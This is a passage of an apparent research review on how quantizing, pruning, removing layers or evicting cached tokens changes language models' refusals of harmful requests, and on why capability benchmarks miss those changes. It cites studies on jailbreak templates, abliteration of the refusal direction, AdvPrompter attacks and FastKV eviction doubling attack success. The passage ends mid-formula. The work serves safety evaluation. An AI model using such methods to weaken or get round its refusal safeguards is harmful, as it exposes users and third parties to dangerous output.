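GGUF files changed refusal rates much less than GPTQ and AWQ files of similar size. When a language model judged the replies, refusal rates changed by at most 2.73 points for the GGUF format Q4_K_M, 8.18 for the 3-bit GGUF format, 16.36 for the 2-bit one, 51.36 for GPTQ and 56.82 for AWQ. Q4_K_M, GPTQ and AWQ all store weights in roughly 4 bits, so the number of bits does not explain the difference between them. Kadadekar still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M copies after cross-checking the safety results, and does not treat the format as safe by default.

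Kadadekar also correlated quality metrics with safety metrics across the copies of each model. All 36 pairs of metrics correlated positively in some models and negatively in others. BERTScore, for example, correlated positively with the refusal rate in three models and negatively in the other three. A screening rule based on quality would therefore work for some models and give misleading results for others.

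If quality and refusal were unrelated, about 35 of the 36 pairs would still split by chance. Each correlation would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all six signs in a pair would agree only once in 32 times. The split in all 36 pairs is good evidence against a strong relationship that holds for every model, but it is not evidence that quality and safety truly move in opposite directions in some of them, especially since each correlation uses fewer than ten copies. Kadadekar therefore rests the main claim on the table of hidden failures.

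### How much of the loss comes from rounding

The table shows that similarity to a reference text can hold steady while refusals fall sharply, but not that MMLU scores would have held steady too. Kadadekar ran a further 485 questions from MMLU and ARC (a set of school science questions) on each copy as a separate check of capability, but the paper does not report the scores. The one-billion-parameter model's 8-point gain in similarity after 4-bit rounding is more likely to come from shorter answers or a change in style than from a real improvement.

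Kadadekar also used different software, running the GGUF files in Ollama, a program built on llama.cpp, and the other copies in the AutoAWQ and AutoGPTQ libraries. Since each model has only one baseline in the matrix, the comparisons for AWQ and GPTQ probably combine the effects of rounding and of changing programs. Two programs can format the same conversation differently, and a chat model may refuse less often when the format differs from the one it learned in training. A change of format could raise BERTScore while lowering the refusal rate. Running a 16-bit copy in each library would have separated the effects of rounding and software.

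Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, gave all 520 AdvBench requests to Llama-3.2-1B before and after rounding its weights to NF4, a 4-bit format whose 16 values are spaced to suit the usual distribution of weights. The share of requests that the model did not refuse rose by only 0.4 points, and only 0.8% of outcomes changed. In Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same model, the refusal rate fell by 62 and 68 points. The prompts and rounding methods differ, but such a large gap suggests a problem with those particular copies, or with how they were run, more than a general weakness of 4-bit weights.

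One of the nine hidden failures also depends on how refusals are counted. The 3-bit copy of Llama-3.2-1B lost 13.64 points by the direct count, but under the judge's labels no copy in that format changed by more than 8.18 points, which is below the 10-point threshold. The larger losses don't depend on the counting method in this way. Kadadekar had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies. It agreed with the first on 89.9% of them, and Kadadekar reports that none of the ten copies changed category.

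The losses in the table are all whole multiples of 1/220, which suggests that the refusal rates come from 220 prompts. A loss of 12.27 points would then mean 27 fewer refusals, and a loss of 68.18 points would mean 150 fewer. The table has no confidence intervals, and the three or four smallest losses are less certain than the rest.

### Accuracy and refusal can rank copies differently

A clinical audit that measured quality with ordinary accuracy tests found a smaller hidden loss of safety. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) tested five models with seven to eight billion weights, two general and three adapted to medicine. They made 8-bit and 4-bit GPTQ copies of each. At 4 bits, Qwen2.5-7B lost 1.7% of its score on MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance questions, and 17.8% of its refusals on MedSafetyBench, a set of 450 requests that violate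 medical ethics.

Both figures are relative to the original score. In absolute terms, accuracy fell from 29.7% to 29.2%, and the refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, or about 30 fewer refusals. Twagirayezu and Mitra describe this as one in six of the original refusals turning into compliance. But this is a net change, so more of the original refusals may have turned into compliance.

MedMCQA is poor evidence that the model kept its medical knowledge. Its questions have four options, so guessing earns about 25%, and a model that starts at 29.7% can't fall far before it reaches that level. MedQA, based on the American medical licensing exam, is better evidence. Qwen2.5-7B scored 59.6% on it before rounding and 58.9% after. The evidence for the drop in refusals is weaker. If the two refusal rates came from independent samples of 450, they would differ by about two standard errors, and Twagirayezu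 and Mitra single out this model partly because its drop was the largest of five. The refusal counts also depend on a keyword classifier. A paired comparison of individual replies could show whether the drop is more than chance.

By contrast, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B refused 5.6% more often in relative terms, though Twagirayezu and Mitra suspect a classifier error. The copy scored almost the same as the original on MedQA, a multiple-choice exam (53.1% against 53.3%), but its score on HealthBench, which tests free-form replies in medical conversations, fell from 49.4% to 38.0%. Each model graded its own HealthBench replies, so quantization may have changed the grading as well as the replies. If the HealthBench decline is real, a multiple-choice exam can miss a large loss of useful ability as well as a decline in refusals.

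Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, compared several quantization methods on the same two models, so their results can show whether the highest-quality copy is also the safest. To build their safety test, they asked GPT-4o how likely a model would be to decline each question in an existing collection, XSafety, then reviewed the highly rated questions by hand. The resulting set, OpenSafetyMini, has 1,067 questions, and its score is the share of replies that a judge labels safe. A reply can be safe without being a refusal, for instance if it answers a dangerous question responsibly.

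Kharinaev and colleagues measured factual accuracy with HotpotQA, where the model must find an answer in supplied passages, two of which are distractions. Besides AWQ, their 4-bit methods were QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, and QUIP#, which rounds each group of weights to an entry in a shared list.

| Model | 4-bit method | Correct answers on HotpotQA (%) | Safe replies on OpenSafetyMini (%) |
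|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None (original) | 68.4 | 93.1 |
| | AWQ | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| | QUIP# | 66.6 | 84.4 |
| | QUIK | 65.5 | 93.3 |
| Mistral-7B | None (original) | 71.8 | 84.8 |
| | AWQ | 70.8 | 83.1 |
| | QUIP# | 69.8 | 79.5 |
| | QUIK | 51.9 | 76.4 |

The most accurate copy of Mistral was also the safest, but the safest copy of Llama was the least accurate. Llama's QUIP# copy lost 8.6 points of safety but only 1.8 points of accuracy. A quality check that works on one model can therefore fail on another of about the same size. QUIK ranked first on safety for Llama and last for Mistral, so no method was best for both models. According to Twagirayezu and Mitra, a later version of the study, which covers 66 quantized copies of four models, reaches the same conclusion about methods.

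The safety differences in the table are usually larger than the accuracy differences. Points on the two tests measure different things, so this does not mean that rounding damages safety more. A question chosen because models tend to decline it may also be more sensitive to rounding than an ordinary factual question.

### Multiple-choice and free-form safety tests

Like MMLU, some safety benchmarks don't measure whether a model complies with harmful requests. SafetyBench, for example, has 11,435 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as illegal activities, mental health and privacy. It tests whether a model can recognize the safe option, but a model that does so every time may still write instructions for the unsafe one when a user asks.

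Kharinaev and colleagues tested an "abliterated" copy of Llama-3.1-8B, with its refusal direction deliberately removed. On OpenSafetyMini, the share of safe replies fell from 93.1% for the original to 63.3% for the abliterated copy. On SafetyBench, both scored 73.9%, and the abliterated copy scored higher on questions about illegal activities (70.5% against 46.4%). A quantized copy could therefore lose many of its refusals and keep its SafetyBench score. SafetyBench did register other damage, such as the 4-bit QUIP# copy's drop to 63.3%.

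Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, ran both kinds of test on Qwen3-4B, with 300 items per benchmark. Their multiple-choice safety tests covered bias, truthfulness and moral judgement. In the free-form tests, the model replied to harmful requests from SORRY-Bench and to DeceptionBench requests that called for deception, and a second language model judged the replies. The table shows some of the results. INT4 is a simpler 4-bit format than AWQ.

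| Test | What the percentage counts | Original | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | Correct answers | 71.6 | 70.5 | 67.3 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Correct answers | 51.5 | 50.3 | 51.9 |
| ETHICS (multiple choice) | Correct answers | 68.2 | 65.0 | 62.9 |
| InFoBench (free-form) | Instructions followed | 83.3 | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| WildChat (free-form) | Ordinary requests fulfilled | 66.0 | 62.3 | 57.7 |
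| SORRY-Bench (free-form) | Harmful requests fulfilled | 14.7 | 11.0 | 19.0 |
| DeceptionBench (free-form) | Deceptive replies | 42.7 | 45.3 | 53.7 |

On the multiple-choice tests, general ability and safety-related judgement declined by similar amounts at INT4. On the free-form tests, the INT4 copy followed explicit instructions almost as well as the original, but its rate of deceptive replies on DeceptionBench was 11 percentage points higher. Someone who checked only InFoBench and TruthfulQA would have seen a change of about one point or less. The 4.4-point drop on MMLU would have given some warning.

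The rise on SORRY-Bench is weak evidence of a change, at 13 more fulfilled requests out of 300, or about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of replies were independent samples. The rise in deceptive replies is larger, at 33 requests, or about 2.7 standard errors. Agnihotri and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no repeats and computed no confidence intervals. The free-form prompts also came with five worked examples, while the multiple-choice prompts had none, and none of the multiple-choice tests dealt with refusal. The difference in results between the two kinds of test may therefore come from the subject matter as much as from the need to write a reply.

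Free-form tests have a different weakness, because they require the model to produce coherent text. Agnihotri and colleagues found that INT4 rounding raised the share of harmful requests that a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, was counted as fulfilling from 56.7% to 77.6%. But they also marked 42% of its replies as incoherent, up from 3.1%, because more than 30% of the three-word sequences in those replies were repeats. Both percentages refer to the same 450 requests, so at least 19.6% of the replies must have been both incoherent and counted as fulfilling the request, which is nearly as large as the whole rise of 20.9 points. Much of the apparent loss of refusals may therefore be a broken model repeating itself. The model's multiple-choice scores showed little of this damage. Its TruthfulQA score rose by 3 points, even though its rate of correct programs on HumanEval, which requires writing code,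 fell from 41.5% to 9.2%.

Labeling unsafe and unusable replies separately avoids this confusion. Kharinaev and colleagues had five linguists label the replies of four versions of Llama-3.1-8B as safe, unsafe, ambiguous or erroneous. With 2-bit QUIP#, safe replies fell from 90.6% to 78.8%. Unsafe replies rose from 7.4% to 13.5%, which accounts for about half of that drop, and gibberish and repetition rose from 0.7% to 6.3%, which accounts for nearly all the rest. With 4-bit QUIK, all these rates stayed within half a percentage point of the original model's.

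### Little change, or more refusal

*Q-resafe* (2025) reports that every quantization technique in its tests weakened safety. Several other audits contradict this as a general claim. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) varied both factors together. According to Abbas and colleagues' summary, standard 4-bit quantization was close to neutral for safety in most models, and sampling temperature had a larger effect. Kaya adds that some models refused more often after quantization.

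Sampling temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks another, so the same model can refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next. Most people use chat models with some randomness, but in the audits by Twagirayezu and Mitra and by Abbas and colleagues, the models always picked the most probable token. A change that appears large in such a test may be small compared with the variation a user would already see between runs.

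Kaya's results make it plausible that random sampling explains many of the changes in individual replies. When Kaya started Llama-3.2-3B's replies with a few compliant words and sampled the rest, two runs of the 16-bit model differed in outcome on 18.9% of harmful requests, and a run of the 16-bit model and a run of the 4-bit copy differed on 19.4%. For Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 15.1% and 18.1%, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. But similar numbers of changed replies do not rule out a shift in the overall rate, such as the one Kaya found in Qwen2.5-3B without sampling.

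In paired tests on AdvBench, Abbas and colleagues compared eight chat models of 135 million to 1.7 billion weights with their 4-bit NF4 copies. The share of requests that the model did not refuse rose significantly in four models, by 4.0 to 18.5 percentage points. In the other four, it rose or fell by at most 1.2 points, and none of these changes was significant. At 8 bits, the only significant change was a 10.2-point drop in SmolLM2-1.7B, the model with the largest increase at 4 bits. Quantizing the same model to 8 bits and to 4 bits can therefore change its refusal rate in opposite directions.

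SmolLM2-1.7B's capability scores also did not reliably reflect changes in its safety behavior. At 4 bits, 28.1% of its AdvBench outcomes changed, while its TruthfulQA score fell by an insignificant 0.6 points. On HaluEval, where the model must prefer a correct answer to an invented one, Abbas and colleagues found a clear gain of 9.8 points when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, but a clear loss of 13.6 points when they scored the same questions by the probabilities of answer letters.

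In several tests, quantized models appeared to refuse more requests or resist attacks better. Agnihotri and colleagues found that the AWQ copy of Qwen3-4B fulfilled harmful requests at a rate 3.7 percentage points lower than the original, a difference of only 11 requests. It also followed instructions less well. In Kaya's tests, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreaks. Kharinaev and colleagues cite an earlier study, *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024), in which quantized models resisted complex jailbreaks better than the originals. To comply with a complex jailbreak, a model must follow a role-play or decode a disguised request. A copy that has lost some of that skill may resist the attack simply because it cannot follow it.

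A model that refuses more often can also refuse more harmless prompts, and Abbas and colleagues measured this over-refusal with XSTest. The average over-refusal rate across all eight models was nearly the same at 16 bits (18.6%) and 4 bits (19.1%), because increases in some models offset decreases in others. The 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-0.5B refused 22.4 percentage points more of the harmless prompts than the original, while the 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 15.2 points fewer. Two other models also changed significantly, again in opposite directions.

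Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 99.8% of AdvBench requests at 16 bits and 99.0% at 4 bits, so quantization barely changed its score on that test. Yet the 4-bit copy was much more likely to answer harmless prompts that look harmful. That may be an improvement in itself, but it shows that the boundary between what the model refuses and what it answers had moved. AdvBench could not detect this shift because its requests fall well within what the model refuses. A separate test would be needed to determine whether the 4-bit copy also answers more borderline harmful requests.

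### Why the audits disagree

Different 4-bit copies of a model can behave very differently, so an audit covers only the particular files it tests. In the study by Kharinaev and colleagues, the share of safe replies from 4-bit copies of the same Llama model ranged from 84.4% to 93.3%, depending on the quantization method. The same method can also produce different copies when the calibration text changes. Twagirayezu and Mitra made two 4-bit GPTQ copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one calibrated on Wikipedia articles and the other on questions from the MedQA training set. The first scored 53.1% on MedQA and the second 26.9%. They did not repeat their refusal test on the second copy, but if calibration text can halve an exam score, there is little reason to expect it to leave refusals unchanged.

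An audit's result also depends on how difficult its requests are. On the original XSafety questions, the AWQ and QUIK copies of Llama-3.1-8B both gave safe replies 93.2% of the time, about half a point less than the unquantized model. On the harder OpenSafetyMini questions, the QUIK copy still matched the unquantized model, but the AWQ copy scored 3.6 points lower. Kharinaev and colleagues would have found the two copies equally safe if they had used only the easier set. This fits the margin argument, and it means that a finding of no change applies only to requests of similar difficulty.

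The audits disagree partly about what counts as a change. Twagirayezu and Mitra's clinical study reports the 6.6-point drop in Qwen2.5-7B's refusals as 17.8%, because it divides the drop by a low starting rate. Kadadekar's rule would not have counted this drop, since it requires one of 10 points. Abbas and colleagues use a paired significance test, and found a rise of 4.0 points in one model significant. All three could examine the same quantized copy and reach different verdicts. Readers could apply their own threshold if audits reported the change in rate, the number of requests and the number of flips in each direction.

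Few of the models in these audits have more than eight billion weights, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models that companies run in data centres. The audits also concern ordinary rounding, but Kaya notes that quantization can be exploited deliberately.

Kaya proposes two explanations for the differences that remain. Any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding might shift refusals in a direction that depends on the model, in which case audits of different models would disagree even if they all used the same method. Alternatively, the direction might depend on the pattern of errors that a rounding method leaves, in which case refusals could shift in opposite directions in two copies of one model with the same number of bits. The range of results among the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B favours the second explanation, but not conclusively, because the methods used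 to make them also leave errors of different sizes.

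## Evidence from pruned models

The concern that compression can hide its damage began with pruning, in networks that classify images.

### Steady accuracy, uneven losses

In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) pruned image classifiers by removing their smallest weights in stages during training. Their largest test used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning to separate the effect of pruning from variation between training runs. For each category, they tested whether accuracy had changed by more or less than overall accuracy. They also counted the images whose most common predicted label differed between the pruned and unpruned groups of networks.

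| Change to the network | Overall accuracy (%) | Categories that changed significantly relative to the average | Images whose most common label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 30% pruned | 76.46 | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| Rounded to 16 bits | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| Rounded to 8 bits (fixed-point) | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

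Pruning removed 70% of the weights and lowered overall accuracy by less than two points, but accuracy on more than a third of the categories shifted relative to the average. Some categories gained and others lost, and the average loss was far larger than the average gain.

The affected images were mostly hard ones. Unpruned networks labelled about 40% of them correctly, compared with 77% of all images. Hooker and colleagues also had 85 people examine 1,230 images. The participants found that 44% of the affected images required a fine distinction, such as between two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of the others. The margin argument predicts this, since the network's decision on such an image is likely to be close.

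The evidence is weaker at milder levels of compression. With 1,000 categories and a 5% significance threshold, about 50 would pass the test by chance, so 68 is not many more. Rounding to 16 bits, which barely alters a network, changed the usual label of almost as many images as 50% pruning did. Hooker and colleagues conclude that quantization does less uneven damage than pruning, but they base this on comparing 8-bit rounding with 90% pruning. At the same overall accuracy of 76.46%, 8-bit rounding affected more categories than 30% pruning.

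Pruning a chat model could do much of its damage on a small group of inputs, harmful requests, just as it did on the hard photographs for these image networks. Image classifiers can't refuse requests, so this idea had to be tested on language models.

### The first broad audits of language models

In *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested three models with 13 billion weights each: Llama-2, its chat version, and the chat model Vicuna. They halved the size of each model in two ways, by 8-bit rounding and by pruning in the 2:4 pattern. They pruned by three methods: dropping the smallest weights, Wanda, and SparseGPT, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the missing ones. They then tested the models on MMLU and on eight dimensions of trustworthiness: stereotypes, toxicity, privacy, fairness, ethics and three kinds of robustness to misleading or unusual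 input.

On a scale of 0 to 100, 8-bit rounding lowered every measure by less than 3 points, while pruning lowered at least three by more than 5. Pruning also gave worse results on MMLU, so a capability check would have given some warning. The better examples of hidden damage in this audit come from 3-bit quantization. A 3-bit AWQ copy of Llama-2 Chat lost about 3 points on MMLU and as many as 10 on fairness. A 3-bit GPTQ copy lost about 8 points on MMLU and about 50 on toxicity. It replied to 80% of the toxicity prompts, while the higher-precision versions replied to between 10% and 60%. Hong and colleagues suggest that the GPTQ copy had become worse at following instructions, including the standing instruction to avoid toxic content.

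In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tested a wider range of pruning levels, removing 10% to 60% of the weights using four pruning methods. They pruned the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 and of Tülu-2, which is Llama-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions, and compared the results with those of 8-bit and 4-bit quantization. Besides perplexity and MMLU, they measured toxic and biased text, biased answers to questions about social groups, and how well the models predicted African American English.

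Quantized copies mostly kept the original's performance, toxicity and bias. Pruned copies showed a significant rise in perplexity at 30% pruning and began to diverge sharply from the original at about 40%. When Xu and colleagues removed the smallest weights, toxicity scores eventually fell close to zero because the output was no longer language and the automatic classifier rated it harmless. Bias on BBQ, where the model only has to choose an answer, rose as accuracy fell. Judged by toxicity scores alone, the heavily pruned models would therefore have seemed safer.

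Averages also hid changes within the bias tests. Llama-2-13B's overall bias score moved little under compression, but its 8-bit copy became 9.4 points more biased on questions about age and 1.2 points less biased on questions that combined race and gender. Changing the pruning level by 10 points could considerably alter the bias against a single group while the overall score stayed about the same.

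Neither audit establishes how pruning affects refusals. Xu and colleagues tested for toxicity and bias but did not test responses to harmful requests. Hong and colleagues reported a refusal rate, but they counted any reply outside the expected set of answers as a refusal, including confused replies.

### Moderate pruning that increased refusals

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, tested jailbreaks directly and found that pruning improved resistance to them. They wrote 225 harmful tasks and put each one into ten jailbreak templates, for a total of 2,250 prompts. They used Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers of three models with 7 billion weights each.

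Pruning raised Llama-2 Chat's refusal rate by an average of 8.5% across five kinds of harmful task. The refusal rate peaked at 20% pruning, and at 30% the model refused less often than the unpruned version. Vicuna also improved with pruning of up to 20%. Mistral, which had refused the fewest jailbreaks before pruning, did not improve.

At 20% pruning, Llama-2 Chat's MMLU score fell only from 48.32 to 47.49, and its perplexity rose from 6.94 to 7.16. Hasan and colleagues conclude that the model did not become safer because it understood the prompts less well. Their scoring supports this, because they counted a failed attempt at a harmful task as a successful jailbreak, so a model that tried to help and produced nonsense would have looked less safe.

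They propose that light pruning acts as regularization, reducing overfitting to the training data. Attention was more concentrated in the pruned models, which they suggest made the models less distracted by the story wrapped around a harmful request. Jailbreak templates also raised perplexity more in the pruned models, as if the artificial wording stood out more. These measurements show that the models processed the prompts differently, but not that the difference caused the extra refusals.

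The result has several other limits:

- Attention layers hold about a third of the weights in a model like Llama-2-7B, so 20% pruning removed only about 6% of the whole. Hasan and colleagues focused on these layers after finding that pruning other parts improved safety less.
- None of the benchmarks measured over-refusal, so the pruned model may have become more cautious about harmless requests too.
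- When they put AdvBench requests into the same templates, the original model already refused 5,699 of 5,720, and the copy pruned by 20% refused seven more.
- Their test of an automated attack used ten requests. The attack succeeded on four with the original model, none at 30% pruning and four again at 40%. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the result at 30%, but Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts, gives about 0.09.

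*Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026) later found a similar difference between models, using a pruning method designed to improve safety. The study used the prompts from Hasan and colleagues and removed half the weights. Llama-2 Chat then resisted 91.6% of the attacks, slightly more than the unpruned model did with a safety reminder in its prompt. Vicuna resisted only 6.3%, though this was better than before pruning.

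Ordinary pruning did not reproduce the benefit in a newer model. In baseline measurements of Qwen2.5-7B from *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), removing 20% of the weights left MMLU within a point of the original and raised jailbreak success from 7.7% to between 8.0% and 9.3%. Removing 50% with SparseGPT raised jailbreak success to 17.3% and lowered MMLU from 71.8 to 66.3, a loss someone might accept for a much smaller model. But the 50% pruned model's score on the programming test HumanEval fell by half, from 68.9 to 33.5, so a broader capability check would have caught the problem.

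Pruning half of a model's weights commonly causes large capability losses. In *UniComp* (2026), a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with half its weights removed by Wanda scored lower than a 4-bit AWQ copy on every capability test in the comparison.

### Removing whole layers

Layer removal has an even larger effect on capabilities. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The original models refused 66% to 97% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, and the pruned ones refused 29% to 51%. The pruned models also kept at most 7% of the original models' scores in mathematics and in function calling, where a model must call a software tool with the right arguments.

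MMLU reflected this damage poorly. SmolLM2-1.7B, one of the four models, kept 87% of its MMLU score but only 6% of its mathematics score. Lucky guesses inflate a damaged model's MMLU score.

*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) compares layer removal with another way of reducing computation. A recurrent-depth model passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times, and using fewer of these passes, or loops, can save time. The Ouro models in the study normally use four. Azizi and colleagues discarded replies that were too repetitive to be useful and calculated refusal rates from the rest. The mathematics scores come from 120 grade-school word problems.

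| Model | Layers or loops | Mathematics (%) | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Usable replies to harmful requests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 layers (original) | 73.3 | 80.3 | 5.3 | 99.6 |
| | 27 layers | 63.3 | 78.4 | 5.3 | 98.1 |
| | 26 layers | 45.8 | 67.0 | 0.0 | 35.0 |
| Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | 4 loops (original) | 77.5 | 87.3 | 4.6 | 100.0 |
| | 2 loops | 69.2 | 70.5 | 6.2 | 99.2 |
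| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 4 loops (original) | 80.0 | 88.5 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| | 2 loops | 78.3 | 86.2 | 6.1 | 100.0 |

Removing one layer from Qwen3 lowered its mathematics score by 10 points, and halving the loops in the smaller Ouro model lowered its score by 8. But Qwen3's refusal rate fell by 2 points, while Ouro's fell by 17. The share of harmful requests that the smaller Ouro model helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%. The larger Ouro model barely changed at two loops, so halving the loops doesn't always weaken refusals at a setting that preserves capability.

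Azizi and colleagues also removed layers from Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the models that Dhoka and colleagues used. After they removed six of its 28 layers, the model refused every harmful request to which it gave a usable reply, though fewer than a quarter of its replies were usable. Dhoka and colleagues removed seven layers, but their model refused at most about half of the unsafe prompts. Their keyword count treats gibberish as compliance, which may explain part of the difference. The two studies may also have removed different layers.

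Despite this disagreement, both studies found that removing layers quickly ruins mathematical performance. Layer removal therefore seems less likely than quantization to cause a hidden loss of refusals, provided that the evaluator tests more than multiple-choice knowledge. However, the tests all used small models, and larger ones may better tolerate losing a few layers.

### Retraining after pruning

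Developers often retrain a pruned model briefly to restore its abilities, but its refusal of harmful requests may not recover to the same extent. Dhoka and colleagues used a form of distillation, training each pruned model to imitate the original by learning from its replies. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, one retraining mixture contained equal amounts of six kinds of data, including safety data made up of replies to harmful requests. A planning program chose another mixture of the same size with no safety data.

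The two retrained copies were almost equally capable. On each of the five capability tests, they recovered shares of the original model's score that differed by at most 4 percentage points. But the copy trained on the equal mixture refused nearly all the unsafe prompts and 59% of the harmless ones, much like the original model, which refused 97% and 51%. The other copy refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. Dhoka and colleagues also calculated a balanced safety score, which averages the rate of refusing unsafe prompts and the rate of answering harmless ones. Both copies scored within 4% of the original. The second copy did so because it answered more harmless prompts, which offset its lost refusals of unsafe ones.

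Both copies still had only about a fifth of the original's mathematics score, so neither would pass as an equivalent replacement. Even so, it would be very hard to tell from their capability scores which one answers half of the unsafe prompts. That difference came from the choice of retraining data, so a developer who chose the data only to restore capability could change the model's refusals without noticing.

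Other work on distillation provides less evidence about refusals. *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs* (2026) includes models distilled on general instructions, but evaluates ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Results are also mixed for low-rank compression, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones. *Decomposed Trust* reports that this method generally improved robustness to adversarial inputs but weakened fairness and the protection of personal details in conversations.

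### Damage to selected parts

Rounding spreads small errors across the network, whereas pruning can delete a component and leave its neighbours intact. Pruning can therefore show whether a behaviour depends on particular weights. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses it to find and remove weights that matter for writing harmful replies but not for following ordinary instructions. In a separate condition, the study prunes away the model's ability to refuse, to test whether the model still produces harmful text.

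*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) shows that pruning's effect on safety and usefulness depends on which weights are removed. Removing 3% of the weights uniformly made a model much less useful and only modestly safer. Removing weights chosen by a targeted search cut the share of unsafe replies from 24.2% to 4.33% in Mistral-Nemo and from 15.8% to 3.83% in Mistral-Small, while largely preserving overall usefulness.

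Ordinary pruning does not target refusals, but its selection rule could still damage them disproportionately. If some weights receive large inputs mainly when the model processes a harmful request, Wanda would be more likely to delete them when its calibration sample contains no such requests.

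## Experiments that drop cached tokens: LongBench and retrieval beside jailbreak resistance

Eviction deletes part of the stored record of the prompt but leaves the model's weights unchanged, unlike rounding and pruning. The model keeps whatever it learned about refusing during training, but it may lose words from the request or a rule that the developer placed at the start of the conversation.

### How an eviction method chooses tokens

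SnapKV, a 2024 method that several later ones build on, ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the end of the prompt. In each attention head, it takes four steps, as Feng and colleagues describe them:

1. It computes how much attention the last few dozen tokens, known as the observation window, pay to each earlier token. This is the softmax of *q*·*k*/√*d*, for a query *q* and a key *k* of length *d*.
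2. It pools each token's attention with that of its neighbours, which favours short phrases over isolated words.
3. It averages the result over the window.
4. It keeps the window and the highest-scoring earlier tokens, up to a fixed budget, and deletes the rest.

Each head selects its own tokens, so a token that one head deletes can remain in another. FastKV, a 2025 method, adds a harsher step, which Ni and Lao (2026) describe in *AnchorKV*. All tokens pass through the layers up to a chosen one, where FastKV scores them by attention and sends only a set fraction on to the remaining layers.

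The two methods also act at different times. SnapKV deletes cache entries after the model has processed the prompt, so the first token of the reply can still depend on the whole prompt. FastKV drops tokens while the model is processing the prompt, so the later layers have only the remaining tokens to work with, even for the first token of the reply. Since the first few tokens often determine whether a reply becomes a refusal, FastKV could plausibly affect refusals more than SnapKV does.

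### Attack success and benchmark scores under FastKV

Ni and Lao tested FastKV on Llama-3.1-8B with AdvPrompter, an attack in which a second language model writes fluent text to get a harmful request answered. The attacking model was Llama-3.1-8B itself in one setting and Mistral-NeMo in the other. They ran each attack with ten random seeds, both with the full cache and with FastKV keeping 25% of the tokens. They also ran the usual 16 LongBench tasks.

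| Measure | Full cache | FastKV |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench average | 49.23 | 47.64 |
| Passage retrieval | 99.50 | 99.50 |
| Question answering over several documents (HotpotQA) | 55.52 | 54.38 |
| Summaries of government reports | 35.22 | 28.38 |
| Summaries of news | 27.19 | 21.64 |
| Attack success, Llama as attacker (%) | 44.0 | 50.6 |
| Attack success, Mistral-NeMo as attacker (%) | 29.9 | 63.2 |

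Attack success more than doubled in one of the two settings, even though the average and the retrieval score changed little. The individual task scores are a clearer warning, since both summarization tasks in the table lost about a fifth of their score. The summarization tasks, Qasper (questions about scientific papers) and LCC (code) together account for about 80% of the net loss. A small average loss within a task also does not mean that large losses on single requests are rare, as *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction* (2026) points out.

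Ni and Lao offer two explanations for the rise in attack success. In the first, which they call refusal-evidence dilution, the text wrapped around a harmful request draws most of the attention, so the words of the request score low and FastKV drops them. The later layers then have too little evidence to trigger a refusal. In the second, template-mode regression, FastKV drops the words that carry the content but keeps generic verbs and pleas for help. The model then falls back on stock safety text unrelated to the request, such as a list of mental-health resources.

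Dilution might also explain why FastKV helped Mistral-NeMo's attacks much more than Llama's. Ni and Lao suggest that attacks that transfer between models spread their harmful content over more positions, making that content easier for eviction to disrupt. But they do not report which tokens FastKV dropped, so both explanations remain hypotheses.

### A penalty for tokens that look harmful

AnchorKV, Ni and Lao's remedy, changes how FastKV ranks tokens. Ni and Lao first find a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. They use the keys at layer 15, where FastKV drops tokens. They average the keys of 312 harmful AdvBench requests and subtract the average for harmless paraphrases, such as a request for a script that patches security holes instead of exploiting them. When they paired harmful and harmless held-out requests, the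 harmful one scored higher along this direction in 99.6% of pairs.

AnchorKV then scores each token of a new prompt as follows:

score = *a* − λ · *ā* · *h*

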